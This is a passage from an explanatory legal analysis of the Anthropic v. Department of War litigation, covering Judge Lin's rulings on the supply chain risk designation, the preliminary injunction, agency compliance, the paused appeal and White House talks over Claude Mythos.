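The Ninth Circuit and Judge Lin both relied on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), a case about aid to terrorist groups in which the Supreme Court ruled for the government. The Ninth Circuit cited it for the deference that judges owe the president on national security. Lin acknowledged that deference but quoted the Supreme Court's warning that security concerns "do not warrant abdication of the judicial role" and that courts cannot simply adopt the government's reading of the First Amendment.

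In practice, the judge deferred to the Pentagon on which AI to buy and on what terms, but she assessed for herself why the government had acted and whether its measures matched the danger it described. This division is sensible because judges know little about choosing weapons but regularly decide questions of motive. It was also easy to apply here because the government relied on two social media posts and a short memo rather than on secret intelligence.

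In March, Lin left open whether private contract talks can be protected speech by themselves. In August, she treated what Anthropic had told the Pentagon privately about its red lines as protected speech. Her March ruling also did not decide the company's alternative theory, that the government had discriminated against its viewpoint. At the hearing, the government's lawyer suggested for the first time that a more flexible test for contractors' speech might apply. Lin treated that argument as waived because neither side had briefed it.

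She also considered the three measures together, although different officials were responsible for them and may have had different motives. If the measures are considered separately, the evidence is probably strongest against Hegseth, who attacked Anthropic's "rhetoric" in his post and then signed a designation based on the Michael Memo. The evidence against Trump is weaker. His insults were political, but he never mentioned the press, and his only specific accusation was that Anthropic was trying to impose its terms of service.

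## Why the judge found that the Pentagon likely exceeded its authority

Lin also found that Hegseth had probably gone beyond what the statute allows, skipped steps that Congress required, given reasons that were not the real ones, and denied Anthropic a chance to respond. A higher court could therefore reject her view of the officials' motives and still keep the Section 3252 designation blocked. Rozenshtein (2026), in *The Right Remedy in the Anthropic Case*, had urged her to rule on the statute and not on free speech. He thought the First Amendment question was hard and "likely cuts against Anthropic", because a court that believed the government's security reasons would be unlikely to block the designation over "mean tweets". Rozenshtein, a law professor, had filed a brief against the designation and later joined Anthropic's staff, so his doubts about the speech claim deserve more weight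 than his confidence in Anthropic's other claims.

### A statute about covert sabotage

Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. In a memo quoted in the August judgment of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Michael argued that Anthropic's contract terms met this definition by themselves. He wrote that the company was trying to use "unreasonably restrictive terms" to "grant itself an operational veto", and that this "triggers the legal definition of supply chain risk".

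That argument is weak because sabotage depends on the victim not knowing about it, and Anthropic had put its limits in a contract that the Pentagon could read and decline to sign. Lin wrote in the March order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that the law's text concerns "covert acts or hacks" rather than terms that a company openly insists on. The law's history supports her reading. Congress acted after a foreign intelligence service got into classified Pentagon networks with malware on a USB drive, according to Rozenshtein, and a Senate committee wrote of "counterfeit or malicious code and other defects introduced by suppliers".

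The government's lawyers made a better argument than Michael had. The statute covers the risk that an adversary "may" sabotage a system, so the Pentagon does not have to wait until a model has been sabotaged, and the lawyers said that Anthropic's behavior in the talks showed what it might do later. At the hearing, Hamilton said the company was "not just acting stubbornly" but was raising concerns about missions that its own terms allowed, Good Morning America reported. A supplier that objects to uses it has already accepted is harder to rely on than one that only bargains hard. But the evidence was one unnamed executive's remark to a software vendor, and Anthropic had done nothing afterward to stop the use. Lin called it "a pretty low bar" for banning a company from government work.

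Lin also saw no reason why a vendor that argued openly about a contract would turn to secret sabotage. By then, nobody disputed that Anthropic could not access a deployed model, or that the Pentagon had tested new versions before using them. Anthropic might still hide something in a future version, but so might most software suppliers. Lin reasoned that if distrust were enough to make that possibility a supply chain risk, the Secretary could designate any vendor that asked awkward questions, and the debarment rules would offer vendors little protection.

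The government could still hope for deference on appeal, because judges usually accept security officials' predictions about danger. The law firm Jones Walker (2026) expected an appeal to focus on that. Deference would help the government argue that sabotage was likely, but it would help much less with the question of what "sabotage" means. Even a very deferential judge needs some link between the prediction and the facts, and the Michael Memo mostly cited a hard negotiation and bad press.

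### Can an American company be an "adversary"?

The government's brief, as quoted by Rozenshtein, defined an adversary as any "opponent in a contest, conflict, or dispute". That is an ordinary meaning of the word, and Congress did not write "foreign adversary" in this statute. But the definition would also cover a contractor disputing an invoice. Lin found it "deeply troubling" that the government seemed to regard any vendor who pushed back as an adversary, and she called the idea "Orwellian" in her introduction.

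She nevertheless assumed, without deciding, that a domestic company can be an adversary. Judges often do this when the answer would not change the result, and here Anthropic's conduct did not fit the rest of the definition. The assumption makes her ruling harder to overturn, because an appeals court could think that the word covers American companies and still agree with her about sabotage. It also let her avoid excluding cases that Congress would presumably want to cover, such as an American supplier that secretly works for a foreign intelligence service. But because she left the question open, the next American company to be designated will have to argue it from the beginning.

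In *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System*, Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) had argued for a narrower reading, in which the statute does not cover domestic companies. They compared the statute with the law behind Section 4713, which normally gives a company 30 days to respond. They reasoned that it would be strange for Congress to leave that protection out of a law meant for American companies, which have a constitutional right to fair procedure. This is a good argument, though it concerns what Congress probably intended rather than the wording of the statute.

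They were less convincing on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to clearly authorize any power of vast importance that officials claim. Three Supreme Court justices had relied on it in February, when the Court held that an emergency powers law did not let Trump impose tariffs. Blacklisting one company, even an important one, is a much smaller step than taxing the country's imports, and Lin did not use the argument.

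Endrias and Rozenshtein also accepted that the government had "a real argument about reliability". A vendor that can restrict its product during an operation is a single point of failure, whatever its intentions. The government could point out that Section 3252 mentions denying or disrupting the use of a system, which a restrictive contract might do. But the statute lists these as the aims of sabotage or subversion, so a supplier does not become a supply chain risk merely because its contract terms have that effect.

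Other specialists mostly agreed. A contributor to the legal site Just Security thought it "highly unlikely" that Hegseth could meet the statute's requirements, because both sides had said that the talks failed over terms of use. After the ruling, the law firm Fluet concluded in Chambers' *The Department's War with Anthropic* (2026) that officials could not use Section 3252 as a "catch-all exclusion authority", although it warned that other courts might overturn the free speech finding. No court had interpreted the statute before this dispute, so these opinions had not been tested.

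Congress may settle the matter. According to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment*, a defense spending bill for the following year would bar the government from designating a domestic company for declining contract terms. This would protect future suppliers but show little about what existing law allows, because lawmakers amend statutes both to clarify them and to change them.

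### The missing steps

Section 3252 gives a company no warning, which makes the checks inside the government more important. Hegseth repeated the required phrase, that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available", in his written determination, his letter to Anthropic and six identical notices to congressional committees. None of the notices included the discussion of alternatives that the statute requires, and Lin found no such discussion elsewhere in the record.

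The judge inferred that Hegseth had probably never analyzed whether less restrictive means were available. Michael told the court that the Pentagon had considered such means, but he gave no details. Under Ninth Circuit precedent, an agency breaks the law if it pays "mere lip service" to a legal standard and then ignores it.

The Pentagon could instead have let the contract lapse, accepted Amodei's offer to help it move to another supplier, or told contractors on particular projects not to use Anthropic. The government's lawyers later argued that ordinary purchasing rules would not address the risk from Anthropic as a subcontractor. That might have been a sensible reason to go further, but Michael had not given it in his memo.

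Michael also wrote the risk assessment that Pentagon regulations assign to the Under Secretary of Defense for Intelligence. He said that after several reorganizations in 2025, his office had taken over AI supply chain assessments because of its expertise. That may have been a reasonable way to divide the work, but Michael did not say that anyone had amended the regulation or that the intelligence under secretary was unavailable.

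The substitution mattered in practice because an intelligence official would not have spent the previous three months arguing with Amodei, and would have been better able to tell whether there was any evidence of sabotage besides those arguments.

These are the clearest violations in the case. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, built its brief around them, according to *Anthropic vs. DoW #5*. At the next stage of the lawsuit, the government argued that the errors were harmless because Hegseth was committed to his decision and Congress had not asked for more information. Lin rejected that argument in August because fuller information might have changed Hegseth's mind.

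The procedural faults may also be the easiest to repair. Endrias and Rozenshtein thought the Pentagon could probably fix them by going back and following the procedure. Having the right official write the assessment would be simple, but explaining to Congress why the Pentagon could not just stop using Claude would be much harder.

### The order to contractors

The government barely defended the Hegseth Directive's ban on "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The Washington Examiner's *Judge suggests Pentagon’s ‘supply-chain risk’ label is ‘punishing’ Anthropic* quotes Hamilton admitting that Section 3252 "does not go as far" as Hegseth's post. Hamilton knew of no other law that did.

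Endrias and Rozenshtein showed how far the post went beyond the purchases and subcontracts that the statute covers. Amazon and Google are both large Pentagon contractors, and they also provide Anthropic's cloud computing. If they had obeyed the post literally, Anthropic would have lost the computers it needs to operate. Congress used the defense authorization act for 2019 to ban equipment from the Chinese company Huawei from government contractors' systems, but Hegseth announced a broader restriction in one sentence on X. Another contributor to Just Security called this restriction a "secondary boycott", meaning pressure on third parties to stop dealing with the real target.

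The government's lawyers argued instead that the court could not review Hegseth's post. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a judge can strike down only a *final* agency action, one that completes the agency's decision and has legal consequences. The lawyers said the post was just "the beginning" of a process that ended with the formal designation. This argument has some logic, because a sentence without legal force would seem to have no legal consequences, and courts do not normally strike down such statements.

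Lin responded by citing the post itself, in which Hegseth had written "effective immediately" and "This decision is final." Law firms had believed him and told contractors to prepare alternatives to Claude. Hegseth had not withdrawn the post when he signed the designation.

In August the judge added a more practical reason. The Pentagon has wide freedom to choose its contractors, so it could enforce the ban by quietly passing over companies that ignored it. This reason is more persuasive because it explains how an order without legal force can still do damage. The government's argument would also have the odd result that an official could escape review by issuing an order so far outside his powers that it had no legal effect.

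Lin's March ruling also covered the rest of the post, in which Hegseth told the Pentagon to designate Anthropic. She treated that instruction as a final action and found it unlawful because there was no evidence that he had taken any of the required steps before giving it. But in August she said it was "a close call" whether the instruction was final, and found that she did not need to decide.

### Pretext

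The Administrative Procedure Act also forbids "arbitrary and capricious" decisions. An agency fails this test if, for example, it ignores an important part of the problem or gives an explanation that contradicts its own evidence. Lin thought the Pentagon had probably done both, since it had not considered milder measures and had assumed that Anthropic had a kind of access to Claude that the company did not have.

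The judge also found signs of pretext, which is a stated reason that conceals the real one. In the leading case, *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence did not match it. Officials can have several motives for a decision, but the reason they give a court must be genuine.

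Lin inferred, partly from the dates of the documents, that officials had assembled their reasons to fit a conclusion Hegseth had already announced. Michael dated his memo Monday 2 March, one working day after Hegseth's announcement, and Hegseth signed the designation on Tuesday 3 March. Apart from the contractor's background report, every document the government offered in support carries one of those two dates. Lin had found no earlier sign of concern about the supply chain.

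The officials' conduct also fit poorly with the memo. Lin noted that Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act a week before he signed the designation, and that Michael sent his "very close" email the day after the signing. *Anthropic vs. DoW #6* quotes more of the email, in which Michael was still adjusting the wording of a section on bulk data collection.

The government's lawyers answered that an official may start with a preferred result. They later called this an "ex ante preference" and cited *Biden v. Texas* (2022), in which the Supreme Court accepted that officials who already leaned toward a decision had honestly reconsidered it. The principle is sound, since few people take high office without opinions. But the officials in that case spent six weeks reconsidering, while the Pentagon produced its reasons over a weekend and a Monday. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law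 expert whom Rozenshtein quotes, wrote that even if the post was only the beginning, Hegseth had announced the outcome and "directed his subordinates to produce the justification".

The threat to use the Defense Production Act is weak evidence, since the Pentagon could regard Claude as both essential and unreliable.

Michael's email is much harder to explain, because the government can reconcile it with his memo only by giving up its legal ground for the designation. If he believed that Anthropic's contract terms were the risk, as he wrote in the memo, the email makes sense, because better terms would have removed that risk. But the statute does not cover a disagreement over terms. If he feared sabotage, which the statute does cover, new wording on bulk data would not have prevented it.

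Lin concluded that the real motive was probably retaliation for speech, but her finding of pretext does not depend on that. It would also hold if Hegseth had used the designation to force Anthropic to sign, or to frighten its competitors into accepting "all lawful uses", because he gave neither of those reasons. The finding is therefore easier to defend than the free speech ruling, for which Anthropic had to show one particular motive.

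### No notice and no emergency

Harm to a company's reputation does not by itself trigger the Fifth Amendment right to due process. The government must also have changed the company's position in some tangible way, such as by making it ineligible for contracts. In *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), a state law let officials post the names of people who drank too much and barred others from selling them alcohol. The Supreme Court held that the state owed such people a hearing because the posting disgraced them and restricted what they could do.

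Lin found that, through all three measures, officials had publicly called Anthropic a danger to national security and ended its right to compete for federal work. She called the Presidential Directive "a permanent debarment" with no process before or after it. She compared Anthropic with Old Dominion, a dairy company that lost its chance at government contracts after an official decided that it "lacked integrity".

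The government replied that Anthropic still had private customers, so it had not lost the right to pursue its trade. That is a real difference from Old Dominion, whose survival was at stake. But the test that Lin borrowed from the federal appeals court in Washington is met if the government has broadly shut a company out of contracts in its field, even if the company has not lost its whole trade. The Hegseth Directive, as written, also threatened many of the private customers the government cited.

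Lin applied the balancing test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide how much process Anthropic should have had. Under that test, a court weighs what the person stands to lose, the risk that the procedure will produce a mistake (and how far more safeguards would reduce that risk), and the government's interest, including the burden of those safeguards. Lin gave great weight to both Anthropic's business and national security, so the result depended mainly on the risk of a mistake.

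The Michael Memo illustrates that risk. Anthropic answered the memo's technical errors within three days of first reading it, but by then the company had been under the designation for more than two weeks. The Pentagon could have had the same corrections before it acted if it had sent Anthropic the four-page memo and waited for a response.

The government's lawyers argued that it could act first and hear Anthropic afterward because the situation was urgent. Courts allow this in real emergencies, such as when a suspected terrorist group might move its money before the government can freeze it. Lin saw "no evidence of exigency whatsoever". The only urgent deadline was the one Hegseth had set in his ultimatum. The Pentagon had been using Claude under the same limits for about a year and planned to keep using it for up to six more months. Endrias and Rozenshtein noted a *Wall Street Journal*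 report that US forces had used Anthropic's technology in strikes on Iran hours after Trump announced the ban.

Hegseth had told Amodei in person what would happen if he refused, and Lin accepted that Anthropic knew the government disliked its terms. But Anthropic learned only through the lawsuit the facts on which Hegseth based his claim that it was a potential saboteur. His warning had therefore not given it an accusation it could answer.

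Finally, the government argued that Section 3252 requires no notice and lets the Secretary limit disclosure. Lin agreed that many designations without notice would be constitutional, because the target would be a foreign actor without due process rights or the danger would be urgent. Neither was true of Anthropic, and an official who follows a statute must still obey the Constitution. Secrecy was not a problem either, because the government had put almost all its evidence on the public docket and asked to seal only a vendor's report, for business reasons.

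The judge's finding is strong because even Section 4713, which also covers supply chain risks, normally requires agencies to notify the supplier. Congress evidently thought agencies could often do so without putting anyone in danger.

A limit on disclosure could also have kept the designation out of court, because the statute bars judicial review when disclosure is limited. Endrias and Rozenshtein had predicted that this bar would fail, partly because Hegseth could hardly claim his reasons were secret after posting them on X. They also expected Anthropic's constitutional claims to survive the bar. Lin did not discuss it in her March order.

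### The question she left open about the president

Lin's findings about the statute, the missing steps and pretext concerned Hegseth's two measures, so they gave her no basis for blocking the Presidential Directive. In March she declined to decide Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had no power to issue the directive. She wrote in a footnote that the claim raised "novel issues" and that Anthropic was already likely to win against the directive on free speech and due process grounds.

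The government's defense of the directive was more credible than its defense of Hegseth's order to contractors. Its lawyers called the directive a routine use of the president's constitutional authority to supervise the executive branch. Rozenshtein objected that Congress had given purchasing decisions to the individual agencies, and that none of them had examined whether Claude suited its needs. Congress had also provided a lawful way to impose a government-wide ban. According to Endrias and Rozenshtein, the secretaries of defense and homeland security and the director of national intelligence could each have issued an exclusion order after a review across agencies and 30 days' notice to Anthropic.

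The existence of that route weakens the government's case, but it does not prove that a president may never tell agencies to drop a supplier. Because Lin was cautious on this point, her block on the government-wide ban rested only on the two constitutional claims. In August, she ruled against Anthropic on the question of presidential power.

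## What the injunction changed and how each side responded

Lin explained her decision in the 43-page March order and issued the injunction in a separate three-page document, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026). She suspended the three measures while the lawsuit continued, but she did not order anyone to buy from Anthropic and left the Pentagon free to replace Claude.

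### Whom Lin bound and what she forbade

Lin barred 17 agencies and their heads from carrying out the Presidential Directive. They were:

- the Pentagon and the Departments of State, the Treasury, Commerce, Energy, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, and Veterans Affairs;
- the General Services Administration (GSA), the Office of Personnel Management, the Social Security Administration and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission;
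- NASA, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the Federal Reserve Board, the Federal Housing Finance Agency and the National Endowment for the Arts.

The officials included Hegseth, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Jerome Powell of the Federal Reserve. Lin also bound the agencies' employees and agents, and anyone acting in concert with them. After the hearing, Anthropic had given her evidence that each agency used Claude directly or through another company, had said it would stop using Claude, or helped other agencies get access to Claude.

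Lin left the Executive Office of the President out of the injunction, though it was one of the 18 bodies that Anthropic had sued, because she had no evidence that it had done anything to carry out the directive. She also did not name agencies that Anthropic had not sued, such as the Justice Department, even though Trump had addressed "EVERY Federal Agency". This gap was smaller in practice because the injunction bound the GSA, which supplies AI tools to much of the government.

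The injunction barred the agencies from enforcing the Presidential Directive or anything they had already done in response to it. They could not issue instructions to carry it out, leave old ones in place, or take any other step to further its purposes. Lin imposed the same prohibitions on the Pentagon and Hegseth for the Hegseth Directive and the Section 3252 designation.

She also stayed the effective date of both of Hegseth's measures under a section of the Administrative Procedure Act that lets a judge postpone an agency's action during a lawsuit. An injunction bars particular people from doing something, whereas this kind of stay suspends the action itself. Contractors were not parties to the case, so the stay gave them a stronger legal basis for ignoring the designation.

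Lin wrote that she was restoring the status quo. The government could still do anything it could lawfully have done on 27 February before the two posts. For example, the Pentagon did not have to use Claude and could move to other suppliers as long as it followed the ordinary rules.

Whether an agency could drop Claude therefore depended on its reasons. NASA could do so because a competitor was cheaper, but not because Trump had told it to. This rule is hard to enforce, since an official who wants to please the president can usually find an ordinary reason for changing software. But Lin could hardly have gone further without choosing the government's suppliers herself, and nobody had claimed Anthropic had a right to the government's business.

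The government's main argument about its own hardship was that an injunction might leave national security systems exposed to sabotage by "a hostile and untrustworthy corporate owner". Lin rejected this argument, answering that the government did not have to keep Claude on those systems.

The government wanted a bond because it might have to spend money on "unneeded and unwanted uses" of Claude. A bond is a deposit that can compensate a defendant if an injunction turns out to be a mistake. Lin was not ordering any purchases, so she set the bond at $100. She gave Anthropic until 6 April to pay it, and the government until the same day to report what it had done and certify that it was complying. She also delayed the whole injunction for seven days so that the government could ask the Ninth Circuit for an emergency stay. Anthropic did not object to the delay.

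### The harm that justified it

To get the injunction, Anthropic had to show that it was likely to win its case and that it faced irreparable harm. Courts treat the loss of a constitutional right as irreparable harm, so Lin's finding of likely First and Fifth Amendment violations could have been enough. She also considered the business losses that Anthropic's executives had described in statements filed on 9 March, ten days after the posts.

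Three deals worth more than $180 million had collapsed just before closing, according to the March order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Three government contractors had ended their contracts with Anthropic or had government instructions to do so. Other customers cut their contracts short, reduced them or switched to a competitor, and potential partners asked for the right to withdraw at any time. One partner, which paid Anthropic millions of dollars a year, replaced Claude in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, an agency not involved in the dispute. More than 100 business customers had also sent Anthropic worried inquiries.

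Anthropic also stood to lose a fast-growing government business. Before 2026, it expected its annual recurring revenue from the public sector (the yearly value of its continuing contracts) to reach several hundred million dollars that year. That revenue quadrupled between December and the end of January, and the company forecast billions within five years. After the three measures, it expected the business to shrink substantially or disappear.

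Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, had estimated that the measures could reduce 2026 revenue by hundreds of millions to several billion dollars, depending on how broadly customers interpreted them. Losing government business alone could account for the lower end. Losses in the billions would require many private customers to leave as well, and the Hegseth Directive was the measure that threatened that business. The directive may therefore have been the most expensive part of the government's response for Anthropic, even though the government's own lawyer said it had no legal effect.

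These figures came from Anthropic, which had a reason to make the damage look large, and Rao's estimate was a forecast made during a panic. The lost deals and canceled contracts are better evidence because they had already happened. They were enough for Lin, who needed to find only that serious harm was likely.

Lost money does not usually justify an injunction, since a court can order the loser to pay it back. The government's lawyers suggested that Anthropic could sue for breach of contract in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears claims for money against the United States. Breaking Defense's *Judge grants Anthropic preliminary injunction but Pentagon CTO says ban still stands* quotes Sean Timmons, a former military lawyer, who also thought the government might end up paying for Anthropic's losses. A contract claim could work where an agency broke a particular contract. But Anthropic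 was challenging policies that shut it out of future work, and Lin found that the claims court could neither hear such a challenge nor award damages for it. A contract claim would also do little about a private customer that left because of a post on X.

The government could have weakened Anthropic's case by agreeing at the hearing to an order against Hegseth's ban on commercial activity. It refused, so Lin treated the danger as immediate.

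### What three contractors could do

Three hypothetical military contractors show how much the measures differed. One makes trucks for the Army and runs its customer service chatbot on Claude. Another uses Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write software for a national security system. The third supplies Claude itself as part of a classified system. The table's Section 3252 column follows the interpretation that Justice Department lawyer Eric Hamilton gave at the hearing.

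| Contractor | Hegseth Directive as written | Section 3252 designation as Hamilton read it | Injunction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck maker with a Claude chatbot | Must drop Claude or give up its military business | May keep the chatbot | May keep the chatbot |
| Programmer using Claude Code | Must drop Claude Code or give up its military business | May use it as a tool under a general license | May use it, subject to ordinary contract terms |
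| Supplier of Claude in a classified system | Must stop dealing with Anthropic at once | May not supply Claude for that system | May supply it if the Pentagon still wants it |

The truck maker had the most to fear from the post, although the designation threatened it least. Hamilton had already said that the Pentagon would not end a company's contract over its use of Claude in unrelated work, which the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend's *Anthropic Granted Preliminary Injunction by Federal Court Regarding “Supply Chain Risk” Designation* (2026) called "a critical concession". The injunction changed little about what the truck maker could legally do, but it gave cautious companies a judge's order to rely on, which is safer than a lawyer's answer at a hearing.

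The programmer needed the injunction more, because Hamilton's reading conflicted with the chief information officer's order of 5 March, which had extended the ban to every Pentagon system and defense contract. Given that order, a contractor would have taken a risk by continuing to use Claude Code on military work. Lin removed much of the conflict by forbidding the Pentagon to maintain any instruction that carried out the Hegseth Directive or the Section 3252 designation.

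Hegseth's post put the classified supplier in a contradictory position. He wanted Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months, but he immediately barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. The Pentagon got Claude Gov through such contractors, so if they had obeyed him literally, they would have cut off the service he wanted to continue.

This supplier also gained the least from Lin's order. Its customer, the Pentagon, could still replace Claude by ordinary means, and the supplier faced the separate Section 4713 designation as well.

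### Michael's answer

Within hours of the ruling, Emil Michael posted on X that that other designation, the supply chain risk label under Section 4713, was "in full force and effect" and outside Lin's jurisdiction. When Breaking Defense asked the Pentagon for comment, a spokesperson referred the publication to his posts.

Michael was right that Lin could not review the Section 4713 designation, but it was less clear whether her injunction stopped the Pentagon from enforcing it. Charlie Bullock, a senior fellow at the Institute for Law and AI, told Breaking Defense that some "smart lawyers" thought it did not, which would leave Anthropic in much the same practical position as before. He added that one could also read the order as blocking enforcement.

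The injunction's wording gives some support to the broader reading. Lin barred the Pentagon from taking "any other action" to further the purposes of the Hegseth Directive. Hegseth had ordered a supply chain risk designation without specifying which law to use, so the Section 4713 letter could count as carrying out that order.

The injunction is still better read narrowly, as blocking only the designation under Section 3252. Lin named that statute in identifying the designation she was blocking, and noted that Anthropic was challenging the other letter elsewhere. An injunction covering both would have given Anthropic relief that only the Washington court could grant. Anthropic also acted as though it had not yet won on both. *Anthropic Blacklisting Blocked, For Now* (Mayrell, 2026) reported that the company's spokesperson said it was "still waiting" for the Washington court, and that it sent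 that court a letter arguing that the issues in the two cases "substantially overlap". Mayrell, a lawyer at Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, concluded that Anthropic needed to win in both courts to escape the label's effect on its business.

Michael also called the ruling "a disgrace" and alleged "dozens of factual errors", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026). Newsday (2026) reported that he also said the order would interfere with Hegseth's freedom to run military operations with partners the Pentagon chooses. That seems to conflict with Lin's statement that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. His complaint is stronger if he meant subcontractors. The Pentagon does not choose every company that its contractors buy from, and Section 3252 would have let it also keep Anthropic out of those contractors' work on sensitive systems.

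Anthropic's public response was much milder. The company thanked the court for moving quickly and said it wanted to work "productively with the government", a position it maintained through the spring.

The Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* (2026) reported on the day of the ruling that the military was still using Claude, mainly through Palantir's Maven Smart System. The article cites the Washington Post as saying that Claude had helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the war by identifying and ranking targets. The six-month phase-out allowed this use.

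### How the agencies complied

The injunction took effect on 2 April, when the seven-day delay ran out, Jones Walker noted. That day the Pentagon sent its senior leaders a memorandum about the ruling. The other agencies gave their staff copies of the injunction, according to MLex's *US says it's in compliance with injunction blocking Anthropic risk designation* (2026).

The GSA made the most visible change. In a statement, it withdrew its February decision to drop Anthropic and restored the arrangements in place before the ban (GSA, 2026). It said it would offer Anthropic's models in its own GSA Chat and in its services for other agencies. It also put them back on the Multiple Award Schedule, a list of pre-approved suppliers from which agencies can buy without starting a new procurement each time. Returning to the schedule was probably worth more to Anthropic than regaining any single civilian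 customer, because it let many of those customers buy its models in the usual way again.

The government filed its compliance report on 6 April. According to Mayrell's summary, officials had told staff to stop carrying out the blocked directives, rescinded earlier guidance against Anthropic, restored access to its products "across systems and contracts", and directed contractors to reinstate its services. The government certified that it was complying with the injunction.

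That is the government's account, but officials have good reason to be careful about what they certify to a federal judge. Some agencies also had little to reverse. In August, Lin entered judgment for the government on certain claims because those agencies had taken no relevant action against Anthropic, or only interim measures.

The Pentagon complied without changing its plans. According to the report, as quoted by MLex, it would "continue to transition from Anthropic to other AI providers", which Lin had expressly allowed. But it could no longer rely on the Section 3252 designation or on Hegseth's order to contractors, and had to make the change through normal purchasing decisions or through Section 4713.

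Mayrell reported that the GSA was also moving toward approving a standard contract clause requiring AI companies to permit "all lawful uses" of their products. This could matter more in the long run, because an agency could then turn Anthropic away for refusing a term that applied to every AI company, without calling it a potential saboteur, and Lin's injunction did not prevent that. Mayrell therefore advised AI companies to keep careful records of their dealings with the government, consult lawyers early and avoid technical guardrails that the customer had not approved.

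By mid-April, Anthropic could not win Pentagon contracts but could do business with the rest of the government, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Lin's injunction had allowed it to work with civilian agencies, but the Section 4713 designation still blocked Pentagon contracts. On 8 April, the Washington court declined, for the time being, to suspend that designation, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

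### An appeal the government chose to pause

The Justice Department gave notice of its appeal on 2 April (Tillman, 2026, *DOJ to Appeal Court Order Halting Trump's Ban on Anthropic AI*). The Ninth Circuit gave the department until 30 April to explain why it thought Lin was wrong, according to Newsday. The government did not ask for an emergency stay, although Lin had delayed her order for a week so that it could.

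That choice seems at odds with the government's claim that Anthropic was an "unacceptable national security threat". A likely explanation is that the injunction had little effect on the Pentagon, which could still replace Claude and still had the Section 4713 designation. The government may also have doubted that it would win. Timmons told Breaking Defense that he did not think the Ninth Circuit would be inclined to grant relief.

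On 22 April, eight days before its brief was due, the government asked the Ninth Circuit to put the appeal on hold. It argued that the Washington case raised overlapping issues and was already on a fast schedule. A decision there might "narrow the issues", or make the appeal unnecessary, according to MLex's *US appeal of loss to Anthropic stayed by US Ninth Circuit* (2026). The judges agreed on 27 April and told the government to file a motion within 21 days of the end of the Washington case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

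The request made legal sense, since both courts would have to consider whether the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. It also helped the government tactically, because the Washington judges, who had declined to help Anthropic at an early stage, would now rule before the Ninth Circuit. By making the request, the government accepted that Lin's injunction would stay in force for months.

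On 23 April, Lin set a schedule for the rest of the California case and let it go ahead despite the proceedings in the two appeals courts (Lyskawa, 2026, *Judge Won't Halt Anthropic Calif. Suit Amid DC Circ. Case*). She therefore reached a final judgment in August, before any appeals court had reviewed her reasoning from March. The Ninth Circuit case was still open in October.

### The talks about Mythos

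While the lawyers argued about delays, the White House was negotiating with Anthropic over Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company had unveiled in April. It was Anthropic's most advanced model at the time and was unusually good at finding software weaknesses and working out how to exploit them. Anthropic considered it too dangerous for general release. Instead, the company let selected organizations, including large technology companies and the bank JPMorgan Chase, test the model and prepare their defenses under a program called Project Glasswing, according to Reuters' *Trump says Anthropic is ‘shaping up,’ open to deal with Pentagon* (2026).

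Several government agencies wanted access to Mythos too. The Energy Department helps protect the electric grid, and the Treasury helps protect the financial system, so both had reason to find weak points before attackers did. Axios reported that agencies asked the White House budget office whether they could use Mythos, and that the office replied by email that it was looking into the matter.

An administration official told Axios that every agency except the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic. The official said the Energy Department was worried about a Chinese attack on the grid and had no interest in the quarrel over weapons. A second official agreed that the government had to evaluate every leading model, but accused Anthropic of using "fear tactics" in its warnings about hacking. This official thought the company was using Mythos to find "friendly ears in the government" and that the approach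 was working.

The suspicion is partly reasonable, because Anthropic gained influence by describing its product as dangerous and then deciding who could have it. But the agencies did not have to rely on Anthropic's claims about what Mythos could do. AP's *White House Chief of Staff Meets with Anthropic CEO* (2026) reports that, according to a White House official, any new technology would go through technical evaluation before the government used it.

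Amodei went to the White House on 17 April to meet Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whose department had announced six weeks earlier that it was dropping Claude. A Trump adviser quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the matter had reached Wiles because "everyone's complaining". Both sides tried to keep the Pentagon dispute out of the discussion and focus on how other departments might use Mythos. Afterward, both called the meeting productive.

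Asked about the meeting that day, Trump said, "I have no idea," according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Meeting Was Productive, White House Says* (2026). Four days later Trump, who had vowed in February never to do business with the company again, told CNBC that his officials had held "some very good talks" with the company and that it was "shaping up". He still associated its staff with the radical left, Reuters reported, but he called them very smart and said a deal with the Pentagon was "possible".

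The injunction made this change of tone easier. With the Presidential Directive suspended, a civilian agency could ask for Mythos without disobeying the president, and the talks could go ahead without Trump withdrawing his order. The injunction probably did little more than that. Lin had not required anyone to use Anthropic's products, and the officials who spoke to Axios talked about hackers and the electric grid rather than her ruling.

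Axios' next *Scoop* (2026) cited two sources who said that the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency, also had Mythos. One of them said that others in the department were using it too. The sources did not explain how the NSA used the model, and neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon would comment. Most of the other organizations with access were using it to search their own systems for security holes.

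The government has a possible answer to the charge of inconsistency. An intelligence agency can test a powerful tool under close supervision without relying on it in battle, and some defense officials still told Axios that Anthropic might not be available when the military needed it. Reuters also reported that the Pentagon's ban had important national security exemptions. These points fit a worry about reliability, but they do much less to defend the Michael Memo's accusation that Anthropic might hide malicious functions in its models. If the NSA was using Mythos as most others did, it was searching its own defenses for weaknesses with a model made by the company the memo accused.

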